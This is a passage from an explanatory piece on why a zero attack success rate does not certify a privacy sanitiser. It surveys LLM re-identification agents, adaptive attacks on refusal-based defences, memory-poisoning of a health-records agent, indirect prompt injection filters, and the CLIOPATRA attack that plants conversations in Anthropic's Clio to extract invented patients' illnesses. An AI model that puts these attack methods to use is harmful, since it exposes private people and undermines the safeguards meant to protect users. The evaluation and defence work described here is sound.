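Gemini and Terra both scored zero, but their searches and answers differed greatly. The right person's name appeared in Gemini's search results for 62% of the interviews, compared with 18% for Terra. A name in the results is not itself an identification, but in the main experiment the models went on to identify 91% of the people whose names had come up. When Gemini withheld a name, it nearly always described the identifying evidence, whereas Terra usually returned a blank. In one case, a model declined to name a person but described a research fellow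 in biochemical engineering and named two institutions, details that anyone could type into a search engine.

The instruction changes how the attacker's model behaves but leaves the text unchanged. An attacker could leave it out or use a model that ignores it. Llama 4 Maverick seems to have ignored it, identifying 48% of the people with the instruction and 43% without it. So neither zero would give a publisher reason to think the interviews are safe to release.

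Sanitised text can also point to someone without a model disclosing anything. In *Contrastive Privacy*, Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026) ran four commercial and open-source sanitisers on 1,841 emails mentioning Ken Lay, the former head of the energy company Enron. All four tools left some emails closer in meaning to the original emails about Lay than to the sanitised versions. For three of the tools, the worst case included an email that still contained his name. For Google's Cloud DLP, the name was gone but facts that identified him remained.

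The result of this check depends on the training of the model that measures similarity. In a separate experiment with an invented person, a general-purpose model detected no remaining connection to the person until it was trained further on that identity. A clean result can therefore occur when identifying clues remain but the model hasn't been trained to detect them.

### What an attacker can guess without the text

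Attackers sometimes succeed without any leak. If someone who has seen nothing guesses an attribute correctly 20% of the time, a sanitiser that removes all information about it should leave the success rate at 20%. This is the guessing baseline. If $g$ is the baseline and $a$ is the attacker's success rate with the sanitised text, the attacker's gain can be written as

$$\frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

With a baseline of 20%, a success rate of 60% gives a gain of 0.5, 20% gives 0, and 0% gives −0.25. A negative gain means that the attacker did worse than someone who had never seen the text.

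The baseline success rate for a social security number or a full name is practically zero, so it gives no reason to suspect SurrogateShield's zero. A zero would be suspicious for sex, age group or marital status, because an attacker with a 20% chance on each attempt would fail 50 times in a row only about once in 70,000 tests.

The baseline can be hard to establish because it depends on the guessing method. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) gives an example in which one method yields a baseline of 50% and a better one yields 98%. The same attack can look like a serious breach when compared with 50% but show no gain from the person's data when compared with 98%. The better baseline is the right comparison, because anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from general patterns.

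The three facts known to Xin and colleagues' attacker reveal about 20% of the original record in MedQA by themselves, and 35% in WildChat. The unchanged text revealed 85% of the information and the Azure output 74%, so the tool closed roughly a sixth of the gap between 85% and the 20% that the attacker could have had without the dataset.

Synthetic records generated with differential privacy revealed about 10%, less than the baseline. The score covers only what the attacker can read in the matched record, and here the attacker would have done better to ignore that record and rely on the three facts.

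### Misled attackers and refusals

A success rate below the baseline can mean that the sanitiser has misled the attacker. Paudel, Mandal and colleagues, in *Sanitization or Deception?*, give the example of a man who wants to hide his gender. If a sanitiser replaces a male emoji with a female one, the attacker will confidently conclude that he is a woman. In another example, a user announces the birth of a first child, which suggests an age of 25 to 30. Removing the word "first" and the mention of a baby widens the plausible range, but rewriting the post so the child arrives during the user's exams suggests a student of 20 to 22.

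Both kinds of edit lower the attacker's accuracy, so Paudel and colleagues also measure confidence. Their two measures compare the attacker with someone who knows only the topic of the conversation and always guesses the most common answer for it. If $g$ is how often that guess is right, $a$ is the attacker's accuracy and $c$ is the attacker's average stated confidence, the measures for one topic simplify to

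$$\log_2\frac{a}{g} \quad\text{and}\quad \log_2\frac{c}{g}.$$

A score of zero means no change from the baseline guess, and each unit up or down means a doubling or halving. Suppose the baseline is 20%. An attacker who is right 10% of the time but 80% confident scores −1 for accuracy and +2 for confidence, which indicates deception. If both scores are low, the sanitiser has left the attacker uncertain, and Paudel and colleagues use the word "privacy" only for this case.

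Three language models rewrote synthetic Reddit comments, once to hide an attribute and once to mislead the reader about it. The rewrites meant to hide the attribute lowered both the attacker's accuracy and its confidence. Those meant to mislead generally lowered accuracy further, but confidence was higher than after honest sanitising. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have rated the misleading texts as more private.

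The evidence that deception raised confidence above its original level is weaker. Paudel and colleagues used a statistical test for a fall in confidence, and failing to find a fall does not prove a rise. Their confidence figures are also the attacking model's own ratings, which may not be reliable.

Misleading an attacker can still protect the user, but it may harm somebody else. In AgentDoxx, models sometimes had the right name in their search results but settled on another answer, and in 82% of those cases they named a specific wrong person. An attacker may also see through the deception. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately bad sanitiser in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*. It reverses every sign of a patient's sex that it detects, so that "he" becomes "she" and "wife" becomes "husband". It misled GPT-4o-mini about the sex of 74% of the patients and ranked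 as the most private of the methods compared, on a score that counted only increased confidence in the right answer.

Duong and colleagues then told the model about the reversal and gave it the same texts. The average probability it assigned to the correct sex rose from 25% to 77%. When a question has only two possible answers, an attacker who is always wrong can get every answer right by switching to the other option. SurrogateShield's values are random, so an attacker has no such rule to reverse.

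Even ordinary redaction misled the model on 26% of the patients. Duong and colleagues therefore sort results by whether the text raises the attacker's confidence in the truth by more than five percentage points, lowers it by more than five, or leaves it about the same. A sanitiser should aim only for the third result.

An attacker's refusal to answer is not a success, but it is also not evidence that the information is missing. Duong and colleagues found that, for one attacking model, how refusals were counted determined whether one of two sanitisers appeared clearly more private. They recommend reporting the result both with refusals excluded and with refusals counted as uninformed guesses. Under the privacy instruction in AgentDoxx, Terra refused all 143 times, so excluding refusals would have left no attempts from which to calculate a success rate.

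### Zeros from deleting too much

A sanitiser that returned a blank page would have an attack success rate of zero, apart from lucky guesses, however success was defined, so the rate needs to be reported with a measure of usefulness. Kim and colleagues give each sanitiser one list of details to hide and another to keep, and count a record as a full success only if the sanitiser satisfies both. Including the second list lowered GPT-5's result in the standard test from 74% to 70%, because GPT-5 sometimes removed details it should have kept.

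Yuan and colleagues use another way to avoid rewarding indiscriminate deletion. They count the sensitive values that survive, and also how often the sanitiser failed to list the sensitive value among its replacements. A tool that deleted everything without recognising what was sensitive would do well on the first count and badly on the second. Their own sanitiser leaked 9.7% of the values and failed to list 7.7%.

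The synthetic records in Xin and colleagues' test scored well on privacy but were nearly useless. A language model answered 69% of the medical questions correctly with the original patient descriptions, and 44% from general knowledge with no description at all. With the synthetic descriptions, it got 42%, even at the weakest privacy setting. The privacy score of 0.90 would have looked excellent on its own. These records came from one method using GPT-2, a small and old model, so other ways of applying differential privacy may do better.

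An extreme case comes from a related security problem, in which attackers plant false instructions in an AI agent's long-term memory. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for an agent that handles health records. The planted instructions told the agent to use one patient's data in place of another's. The filter gave every proposed memory a trust score and stored only the memories that scored high enough.

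With GPT-4o-mini, the filter stored no malicious memories, but it rejected all 23 proposed memories, including the harmless ones, so the agent's memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same kind of filter stored 82 entries, 54 of which were malicious.

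## What does a zero show about attacks that were not run?

Suppose a tester has avoided all these problems. The sample was large and typical of real use, close guesses counted as successes, and the sanitised text was still useful. If the attack success rate is zero, the tester knows that the attacks in the test fail, but somebody else may try a different one.

### One success against many failures

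"No attack works" is a claim about every possible attack, so a single success refutes it. No number of failures can prove it.

To put this in symbols, let $s(A)$ be the true success rate of attacker $A$. A certificate has to limit the highest rate that any attacker in the class $\mathcal{C}$ could reach, while a test measures the rates of only a few members, $A_1$ to $A_k$. Sampling error aside,

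$$\max_{1\le j\le k} s(A_j) \;\le\; \max_{A \in \mathcal{C}} s(A).$$

The highest attack success rate in the test is therefore a minimum for the worst case. If the best attacker succeeds 30% of the time, the worst case is at least 30%. When every attacker fails, the minimum is 0%, which was known before the test.

A larger sample lowers the upper bound on the success rate of the attackers tested, but it sets no limit on that of any other attacker.

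### Can a varied set of attacks represent the rest?

A test can still provide evidence about cases it did not cover. Car makers do not crash a car at every speed and angle, but a car that does well in several different crashes is probably safer in others too. Similarly, if many strong and varied attacks on a sanitiser have failed, the next one is more likely to fail as well. This is a good reason to run more than one attack, but how much the results show about other attacks depends on how the tester chooses which ones to run.

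The attacks tested have to represent the strongest ones that people could plausibly run, rather than a random sample. Attackers choose their method, and once somebody publishes one that works, others can copy it. A sanitiser that withstands 49 attacks out of 50 has still failed if anyone can run the one that succeeds.

It helps to check that each attacker succeeds on similar text with weaker protection, but tests by Li and colleagues suggest that this is not enough. After Presidio had masked their 53 interviews, Gemini 3 Flash identified 27 of the interviewees and GPT-5.1 identified 26. Gemini identified nobody in two sets of rewrites by AURA, Li and colleagues' own sanitiser, but GPT-5.4 mini identified six people in one set and seven in the other. If Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini were equally good at attacking these texts, the chance of GPT-5.4 mini having all six successes in the first set would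 be 1 in 64. A tester who had used only Gemini would have reported two zeros, and could have cited the Presidio result as evidence that the attacker was strong.

Variety among attackers matters because similar attackers tend to fail on the same texts. The three models used the same prompt and saw only the transcript, so the test did not cover other methods or an attacker who already knew something about the interviewee. Li and colleagues therefore claim robustness only across the attackers they evaluated, not against arbitrary future models.

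A more representative set of attackers for SurrogateShield might include a stronger model than Haiku, an agent with web search, a provider that holds the user's earlier messages, and an acquaintance of the user. It should also include attackers who have studied the program and can change their approach when an attack fails. The developers did give Haiku some knowledge of the program by telling it which types of value had been replaced.

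### When the attacker takes account of the defence

In a static attack, the attacker chooses a method in advance, without regard to the defence, whereas an adaptive attack uses what is known about the defence. Developers often publish how their sanitisers work, so testers should expect real attackers to adapt.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence called RPS, which adds a string of characters to a user's post that leads a language model to refuse to guess the author's age, location or other attributes. On 525 synthetic examples, Llama 3.1 8B guessed 57.1% of the attributes correctly without the defence. With it, the model guessed none correctly, or 13.5% if each refusal counts as a random guess. By the rule of three, zero successes in 525 attempts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the success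 rate.

Yan and colleagues then tried two adaptive attackers, here called A and B. The table gives the share of attributes that each of two models guessed correctly.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.7% | 57.1% |
| RPS, static attack | 1.7% | 0% |
| RPS, adaptive attacker A | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| RPS, adaptive attacker B | 23.6% | 33.9% |

The 33.9% is about 60 times the upper bound. The bound was valid, but only for the static attack. Trying a single adaptive attacker could also have misled the tester, because attacker A did better than B on Llama 2 but had almost no success on Llama 3.1.

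Yan and colleagues still see "substantial privacy protection" in these results. Even in the worst case, the attacker made 41% fewer correct guesses than on undefended text. But RPS on its own leaves the user's words unchanged, so a human reader, or a model that does not refuse, can still use the clues. Yan and colleagues also combine RPS with a method that rewrites the clues, but these adaptive tests covered RPS alone.

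In a related field, a 0% attack success rate also rose when stronger attacks were run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter called the Sanitizer, which removes malicious instructions rather than personal data. An attacker may plant such instructions in emails or web pages that an AI agent reads, and the Sanitizer rewrites the material without them. The researchers measured a success rate of 0% on AgentDojo, a widely used set of test attacks. They then ran stronger attacks on AgentDojo's suite of tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, and 30% succeeded. New static attacks accounted for 12.5 percentage points of this and adaptive attacks for the other 17.5.

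Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that existing test attacks are too weak and that adaptive attacks should become standard. They also found the Sanitizer less compromised than its rivals. On AgentDojo, its 0% was only slightly better than the 0.47% published for a defence called PromptArmor, but 75.5% of attacks succeeded against PromptArmor in the harder test, so the weak attacks had hidden a large difference between the two. The 30% is not a good guide to privacy sanitisers, because an attacker who plants instructions can choose their wording, while one who attacks a released text usually cannot change it.

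In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences of language models. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

### When failure is the stopping rule

Some sanitisers have an attacker built in. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such design, adversarial anonymisation, which *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) describes as the prevailing approach to anonymising text. An attacker model tries to infer attributes of the author, such as age, sex and location, from the text. A rewriter model then changes the passages that revealed them. The cycle repeats until the attacker can infer none of the attributes or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

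Rewriting a text until a built-in attacker fails is a sensible way to find clues that a fixed list would miss. But that attacker's success rate on the finished texts is then zero by construction, so it is not independent evidence that the texts are safe.

The built-in attacker might fail by luck. Suppose the rewriter changes nothing important, and the attacker misses the clue in one reading out of five, independently each time. The chance that it misses the clue at least once in five rounds is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. About two-thirds of the texts would then pass, and the same attacker would succeed on 80% of them if it read them again. A real model is more likely to miss the same kind of clue every time, and a different attacker may detect that clue.

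Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found this problem in an earlier generation of neural networks. They trained networks to hide writers' demographic attributes from a built-in adversary, until the adversary did no better than chance. They then trained a new classifier on the networks' encodings of the same texts, and it recovered the attributes with substantially higher accuracy than the adversary had.

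Staab and colleagues, who developed adversarial anonymisation, did use separate attackers. They tested the method on comments from 426 real Reddit profiles. GPT-4 correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes from the original comments, 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure tool had masked them, and 41.6% after five rounds of adversarial anonymisation. For one attribute, the commenter's state, GPT-4's success rate fell to zero after two rounds. But GPT-4 had also guided the rewriting, so this zero in particular needed checking with another model.

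Because GPT-4 had judged its own anonymisation, Staab and colleagues repeated the overall scoring with other attackers. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3 Opus largely agreed with GPT-4 for the first four rounds, and in the fifth GPT-4 overrated its own work by about 4%, so judging itself made little difference to the overall result. Weaker models clearly underestimated the leakage. Staab and colleagues warn that their results do not guarantee protection against a more capable attacker or one with background knowledge. When Li and colleagues ran a version of this anonymiser on their 53 interviews, agents with web search still identified 10 to 12 of the people.

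*Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025) builds a phrase-search attack into its sanitiser. The method is meant to stop anyone from matching a sanitised document to its original by searching for a phrase that occurs in no other document. A program looks for such phrases, and a language model rewords them. These two steps repeat until no phrase or combination of up to three phrases points to a single original. On court cases and Wikipedia biographies, the method removed about 99.8% of these links.

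The zero attack success rate measures how well the program met its own stopping rule. Even a small change to the attack can change the result greatly. One version of the program checked only single phrases. In the court cases, 0.1% of the single-phrase links remained, but 43% remained when the attacker could also combine phrases.

Lison and Anderson also tried a separate attack that compared documents by meaning. It ranked the correct original first in the vast majority of cases, and further rewriting hardly helped. In an experiment with the court cases, they had to redact about half the words to prevent such matches, which made the texts barely readable.

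Lison and Anderson consider an attack that requires the full text of the originals less pressing than phrase search, which someone can use after remembering only a few phrases. This is a good argument when the originals are hospital notes, which outsiders can rarely obtain, but a weaker one when they are public court judgments. Lison and Anderson also warn that their method might give "a false sense of security".

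AURA uses the same loop as adversarial anonymisation to decide which passages to mask. Before the loop starts, a model with web search adds to the list of attributes the built-in attacker will look for. After masking, other models fill the gaps with safer wording and help select the final version. Li and colleagues tested the finished texts with three separate web-search agents, so Gemini's zeros did not come from the built-in attacker. For the versions of AURA built on the Qwen models, none of these three agents had helped write the list.

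The separate tests also showed that the three agents identified fewer people when the built-in attacker looked for more attributes. When Li and colleagues ran AURA on GPT-4.1 with only the eight attributes from the earlier anonymiser, the agents identified 8, 10 and 14 people. With the longer list, they identified 0, 4 and 6.

RPS has a similar problem, because Yan and colleagues searched for the string on the same model they used to score it. They also optimised a string on three Llama models and tested it on two others. The share of correct guesses fell from 33.1% to 6.9% on one and from 54.1% to zero on the other. This is better evidence that the defence works, at least against static attacks by closely related models.

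SurrogateShield's zero is not circular in this way, because Haiku played no part in choosing the invented values. It could become circular if the developers repeatedly tested the program with Haiku and fixed each leak until Haiku found no more. They would then need a final test with attackers they had not used during development.

### Attacks that the threat model leaves out

A tester can also exclude an attack before the test begins. *PromptGraph* (Gu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a sanitiser that runs on the user's device and replaces sensitive parts of a prompt with placeholders. The attacker in its threat model is the company that runs the language model. The company provides the service as promised, but tries to learn what it can from the sanitised prompt, the model's reply and the published method. The threat model excludes "attacks using records specific to the user".

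Within those limits, the attacker recovered exact values 4.5 to 5.0% of the time and inferred sensitive attributes 34.5 to 35.2% of the time, depending on which language model answered the prompt. Both rates were lower than for any of the six other methods compared. These rates apply to an attacker with no outside records about the person who wrote the prompt.

Gu and colleagues are right to state openly what their threat model excludes, but the exclusion covers linkage attacks, which use records about particular people. The public film ratings that exposed Netflix subscribers were such records, and so is the staff page that could identify Dana.

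The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the choice of attacker. A provider often has a user's account details, payment records and earlier conversations, and the attack by Pham and colleagues needed only the conversations. Even if both of PromptGraph's success rates had been zero, the provider might still have been able to identify the user from its own files.

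## What happened when Anthropic's Clio was tested again?

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use its chatbot Claude without having staff read their conversations. Clio sorts the conversations into groups, called clusters, and shows analysts a short summary of each cluster. It does not release individual conversations, even redacted ones. When Anthropic tested Clio in 2024, it found no private information in the summaries. In 2026, outside researchers built a copy of the system and extracted the illnesses of invented patients from it. That August, Anthropic reported that another outside team had examined a set of real summaries and identified nobody.

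### From conversations to summaries

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of steps, most of them done by Claude models. First, a small model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user is asking for. It has instructions to leave out names, places, contact details and other identifying information. For Dana's message about the bassoon and her epilepsy drug, it might write that the user wants to know whether to tell an employer about a medical condition.

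Clio then turns these notes into embeddings and clusters notes with similar meanings. It discards clusters with too few conversations or too few user accounts. A larger model reads a sample of notes from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.

Finally, an auditing model rates each summary from 1 to 5. A 1 means the text could identify a person or a small group, a 3 means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, and a 5 means it is entirely general. Clio removes summaries rated 1 or 2.

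Tamkin and colleagues expected each step to catch some of what the others missed. They considered formal guarantees such as differential privacy difficult to apply to free text, and relied on testing instead. Google researchers have since built Urania, a similar system with a formal guarantee. In its announcement, also called *Clio* (2024), Anthropic acknowledged that the system might miss some kinds of private information. It renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

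### The zero from 2024

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues ran it on 5,000 conversations and had the auditing model rate the text at three points. The model rated about 10% of the original conversations 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the notes from the first step. It rated nearly all the cluster summaries 5 and the rest 4.

The zero is a count of cluster summaries, and there were far fewer than 5,000 of them. Tamkin and colleagues assume 100 conversations per cluster when estimating Clio's running costs. At that size, the test would have produced about 50 summaries, and zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%. Another table in their paper lists 25,000 conversations for this test, which would produce about 250 summaries and lower the limit to 1.2%.

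The unit used to count leaks can change the result greatly. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted recognisable strings, such as made-up email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations. A program then clustered the conversations and summarised each cluster by quoting examples from it. The summaries contained 51 of the 1,835 planted strings, or 2.8%. But 50 of the 52 clusters that had any planted strings leaked at least one, or 96%.

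Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and deleted any text that matched patterns for email addresses, phone numbers, ZIP codes or strings like the planted ones. No planted string appeared in the remaining 32 summaries, which partly shows that the filter could catch what it was designed to catch. Mehta presents the benchmark as a stress test, not as a proof of safety.

Clio's test had a similar weakness, because the same auditing model performed the final privacy check and measured how much leaked. If the model could not detect some kind of leak, Clio would not remove it and the test would not count it.

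Tamkin and colleagues checked the auditing model, which correctly classified 98% of 1,237 example summaries. About half of these were harmless summaries from Clio. The others were harmless summaries to which people and models had added fictional private information, such as names, addresses and financial details. This is good evidence that the auditing model detects such details.

The rating scale measures how far a summary narrows down who someone is, not how sensitive the information is. The auditing model's instructions include a summary about a user's severe suicidal thoughts as an example of a 5. That rating is reasonable if the reader is a stranger, because the summary could describe many people, but less so if the reader already knows that a particular person's conversation is in the cluster.

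### An attacker who can add conversations

The 2024 test involved no attacker, and Tamkin and colleagues do not mention planted conversations among the remaining privacy risks. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested that case in *CLIOPATRA*. Their attacker can use ordinary accounts to add conversations to those that Clio analyses, and can read the resulting summaries. If Anthropic does not publish the summaries, the attacker needs an employee who can see them.

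The attacker wants to find out a particular person's illness and already knows the person's age, sex and one symptom, as an acquaintance might. The attacker also knows how Clio works, including the minimum cluster size, and has a list of the 47 illnesses the person might have.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio rather than Anthropic's system. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 100 chats about invented patients, each mentioning the patient's age, sex, symptoms and illness. They added these one at a time to 1,000 real chats from WildChat and ran the copy on them. Anthropic had withdrawn one of the two Claude models in the original Clio, so the copy used a newer one. The researchers also built versions with three other families of models.

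The table's middle column gives the share of patients whose illness was still in the note from the first step. The last column gives the share whose illness the strongest attack identified correctly. A language model that guessed from the age, sex and symptom alone was right 22% of the time.

| Models used in the copy | Illness in the first note | Illness named by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 49% | 39% |
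| LLaMA | 51% | 42% |
| Gemma | 39% | 44% |
| Qwen | 73% | 81% |

The attacker has no influence over the first note, so the figures in the middle column come from Clio's ordinary operation. They are much higher than the 1.5% in Anthropic's test, but Anthropic counted notes that could identify somebody, while Annamalai and colleagues counted notes that mentioned the illness. The illness is often what the user is asking about, so a useful note can hardly leave it out. Clio relies on the later steps to hide it among other people's conversations.

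The attacker's 39% with Claude models includes lucky guesses. The formula for gain over guessing gives 0.22 for that result, against a baseline of 22%, and 0.76 for the 81% with Qwen. Clio's instructions were written for Claude, which may explain part of the difference.

When Annamalai and colleagues gave the guessing model some worked examples, the baseline rose to 36%, close to 39%. But the attacker makes the same guess whenever the summaries reveal nothing, so the attack improved too. The success rate of a simpler version, which searches the summaries for matching words, rose from 34% to 44% with Claude models and from 71% to 77% with Qwen. The gain over guessing hardly changed, going from 0.15 to 0.13 with Claude and from 0.63 to 0.64 with Qwen.

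The paper gives several maximum success rates. The 81% comes from the table for attackers who always give an answer. The paper's conclusion gives 65%, from the table for an attacker who answers only when a summary appears to reveal the illness. With Qwen, this attacker answered in 65% of cases and was almost never wrong. The highest rate, 93%, comes from a table for attackers who know five symptoms and always answer, but guessing alone is right 50% of the time with that much information.

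As with the Netflix attack, the cautious attacker may be the most dangerous of these in practice, because they know which answers to trust.

Annamalai and colleagues also tried to extract a software service's access key, a random 24-character string that nobody could guess. With Claude models, the attacker recovered the key from 56 of 100 chats. The invented users in this test had asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which may have made it easier to extract.

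### Larger samples and the auditing model

A thousand conversations is a small sample for Clio, which Anthropic has run on a million at a time. The attack succeeded much less often as the sample grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the summaries revealed the illnesses of 26 of the 100 patients when there were 1,000 other chats, but only 2 when there were 100,000. With so few successes, the true rate with 100,000 chats could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

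Those two patients barely raise the overall success rate. An attacker who also guessed the illnesses of the other 98 was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing alone.

Annamalai and colleagues argue that a privacy system should be judged by its worst cases, and that exposing even a handful of patients is therefore a serious breach. They also note that Anthropic's own privacy test used only 5,000 conversations. This is a fair defence of testing small samples, but success rates for 1,000 chats are still a poor guide to the average user's risk when Clio analyses hundreds of thousands.

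These attacks ran without Clio's final check, which Annamalai and colleagues tested separately. They gave auditing models Clio's instructions and 163 summaries from which the attacker had confidently read a patient's illness, 26 of them from the version with Claude models. The auditing models rated none of the summaries as a privacy violation and gave a score of 5 to more than half. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditing model for every version made no difference.

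The auditing models correctly stated in their explanations that the summaries contained no names or places, that age and sex are common information, and that the illnesses were generic. A summary that mentions a 42-year-old man with a kidney infection could describe thousands of people, but the attacker was already targeting one particular man.

The auditing model does not detect leaks of this kind, so its zero result in 2024 is not evidence that none occurred. The result is still reasonable evidence that names, addresses and similar details rarely reach the summaries when nobody is trying to put them there.

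Clio's instructions mention only names, places, contact details and the like, so one could object that it was never meant to hide illnesses. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic had claimed that Clio's output reveals no private user information at all. Anthropic has since settled the point in their favour by publishing a threat model, in August 2026, that counts inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition as a harm.

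### The audit of August 2026

Anthropic published that threat model along with the results of a pilot programme for outside researchers. Anthropic (2026) reports that groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran Clio for them and gave them only the summaries and counts, which it later published.

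The later test had more safeguards than the 2024 test. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that staff read every cluster summary before sharing it. They removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, sometimes because a summary described how users had bypassed Claude's safeguards.

Anthropic then gave the summaries to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which studies privacy mainly from the attacker's side. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit, with more available if needed, but no access to the conversations. They could not identify any user or find any other violation of the threat model.

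This zero covers much more than exact recovery of a hidden value. Under the published threat model, an attack succeeds if it links a named person to something they discussed with Claude, or reveals a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, a small group or an organisation. Narrowing a sensitive cluster to about twenty real people may be enough. The attacker may use the most capable AI models and anything a member of the public could obtain.

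The testers did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the summary had kept distinctive wording from the project. Anthropic did not count this as a violation, since the testers could not tell who had used the software. It still plans to require substantially more users per cluster, make the summaries less likely to repeat distinctive wording, and try the testers' method on future releases itself.

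The connection also makes the zero more convincing, because it shows that the testers could extract something Anthropic had not meant to reveal. But it is weak evidence that they would have found a person. The appendix describes no trial in which they searched a release with a known leak, so their chance of finding one is unknown. The test's sample size is one, not 750,000 conversations, because one team made one attempt on one set of summaries. Kaur likewise treats a whole testing campaign as a single attempt.

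Anthropic chose the testers and wrote the account of what they found. It also says it has updated the threat model since the testers received it. The published version lists identifying a software tool among the things that are not harms in themselves and refers to the testers' discovery, so Anthropic must have written at least that passage afterwards.

### The dispute over planted conversations

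Anthropic questioned how practical the CLIOPATRA attack would be, and Annamalai and colleagues object that the threat model for the August audit leaves the attack out. The published version assumes an outsider who works only from the released summaries. It discusses someone who plants conversations to expose another user, but dismisses the danger as "far out of proportion to the reward".

Anthropic gives several reasons why an attack using planted conversations would be difficult. It announces the period a study's conversations came from only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to plant anything or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large amount of traffic and form a large enough cluster, and the resulting summary would have to get past both the auditing model and Anthropic's staff.

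Random sampling is probably the best of these arguments. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 100 (an invented rate), a particular conversation of the target's would have a 1% chance of being in the study. If the attack then worked 2% of the time, as it did with 100,000 chats, it would succeed about once in 5,000 attempts. The planted conversations would also have to be sampled, which would make success rarer still. Annamalai and colleagues accept that sampling would lower the average success rate, but reply that an attacker who can recognise a success can ignore the failures.

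The auditing model is a much weaker argument, since it missed all 163 leaks in the test. Anthropic's staff might do better at spotting leaks. Annamalai and colleagues tried a variant of the attack that kept most patients' ages and sexes out of the summaries, so that a reviewer would have less to notice. With Claude models and five known symptoms, this variant named the illness 64% of the time, compared with 63% for the original attack. But they did not show the summaries to human reviewers, so the effect of the review that Anthropic added in 2026 is unknown.

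Anthropic's conclusion may well be right for most users, since an attacker would need a lot of effort to learn one fact about them. The reward could be much larger if the target were a politician or the head of a company. But the conclusion is a judgement about whether an attack is worth the effort, not a result of the audit. The testers received finished summaries of conversations from April and May, so they could not have planted anything even if the threat model had allowed it. Their zero is therefore evidence only about attackers who read the released summaries, not about those who add conversations before Clio writes them.

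Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic wants to expand the research programme, and Kairouz works at Google and helped to develop Urania. Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by letting outside testers plant conversations in a full-scale run, with invented people as the targets, and count how many of those people's secrets reached the summaries after human review.

Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, took a position between the two before the August release. In *Research highlight*, he criticised Tamkin and colleagues for missing the possibility of planted conversations entirely. He added that Clio might not need a formal guarantee in practice, because Anthropic was not sharing the output publicly, probably had reasonable internal security and analysed only a sample of conversations. He objected that the 2024 privacy analysis relied on none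 of these conditions and presented the design as safe in itself, implying that it would remain safe under looser ones. Anthropic still samples conversations, but since August anyone has been able to download the summaries from the pilot.

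## What kind of guarantee would certify a sanitiser?

A certificate must hold for every attacker in a class, including those who plant conversations, so it has to rest on how the sanitiser works. Sweeney's k-anonymity (2002) is an early rule of this kind. Liu, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Urania* (2025) that Clio's minimum cluster size is a loose version of k-anonymity.

### Hiding in a group

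A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. Publishers usually achieve this by making ages and ZIP codes coarser or by deleting unusual records. This invented table of hospital patients is 2-anonymous on age and ZIP code.

| Age | ZIP code | Illness |
|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | 021xx | Epilepsy |
| 30–39 | 021xx | Epilepsy |
| 50–59 | 021xx | Asthma |
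| 50–59 | 021xx | Diabetes |
| 50–59 | 021xx | Gout |

Suppose you know that your 34-year-old neighbour is in the table. You can't tell which of the first two records is hers, but both patients have epilepsy, so you learn that she has it. The rule limits re-identification but not attribute inference.

The illness of a 52-year-old neighbour is harder to infer because the last three patients have different illnesses, but a nurse who knows which two of them have asthma and gout can conclude that the third has diabetes. A second table can also reveal the neighbour's illness. If the neighbour attended another hospital too, and its patients in their fifties have migraine, diabetes and anaemia, diabetes is the only illness that appears in both groups.

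Two later rules, l-diversity and t-closeness, require a mix of illnesses within each group. They would rule out the first two records as they stand, but they would not stop the nurse. All three rules also require the publisher to decide in advance which columns an attacker might know about. In the Netflix data, an attacker could have known about any of the 17,770 columns.

### A limit on what one record can change

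Differential privacy restricts the procedure that produces the output, whatever the output looks like. Let $M$ be a procedure that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

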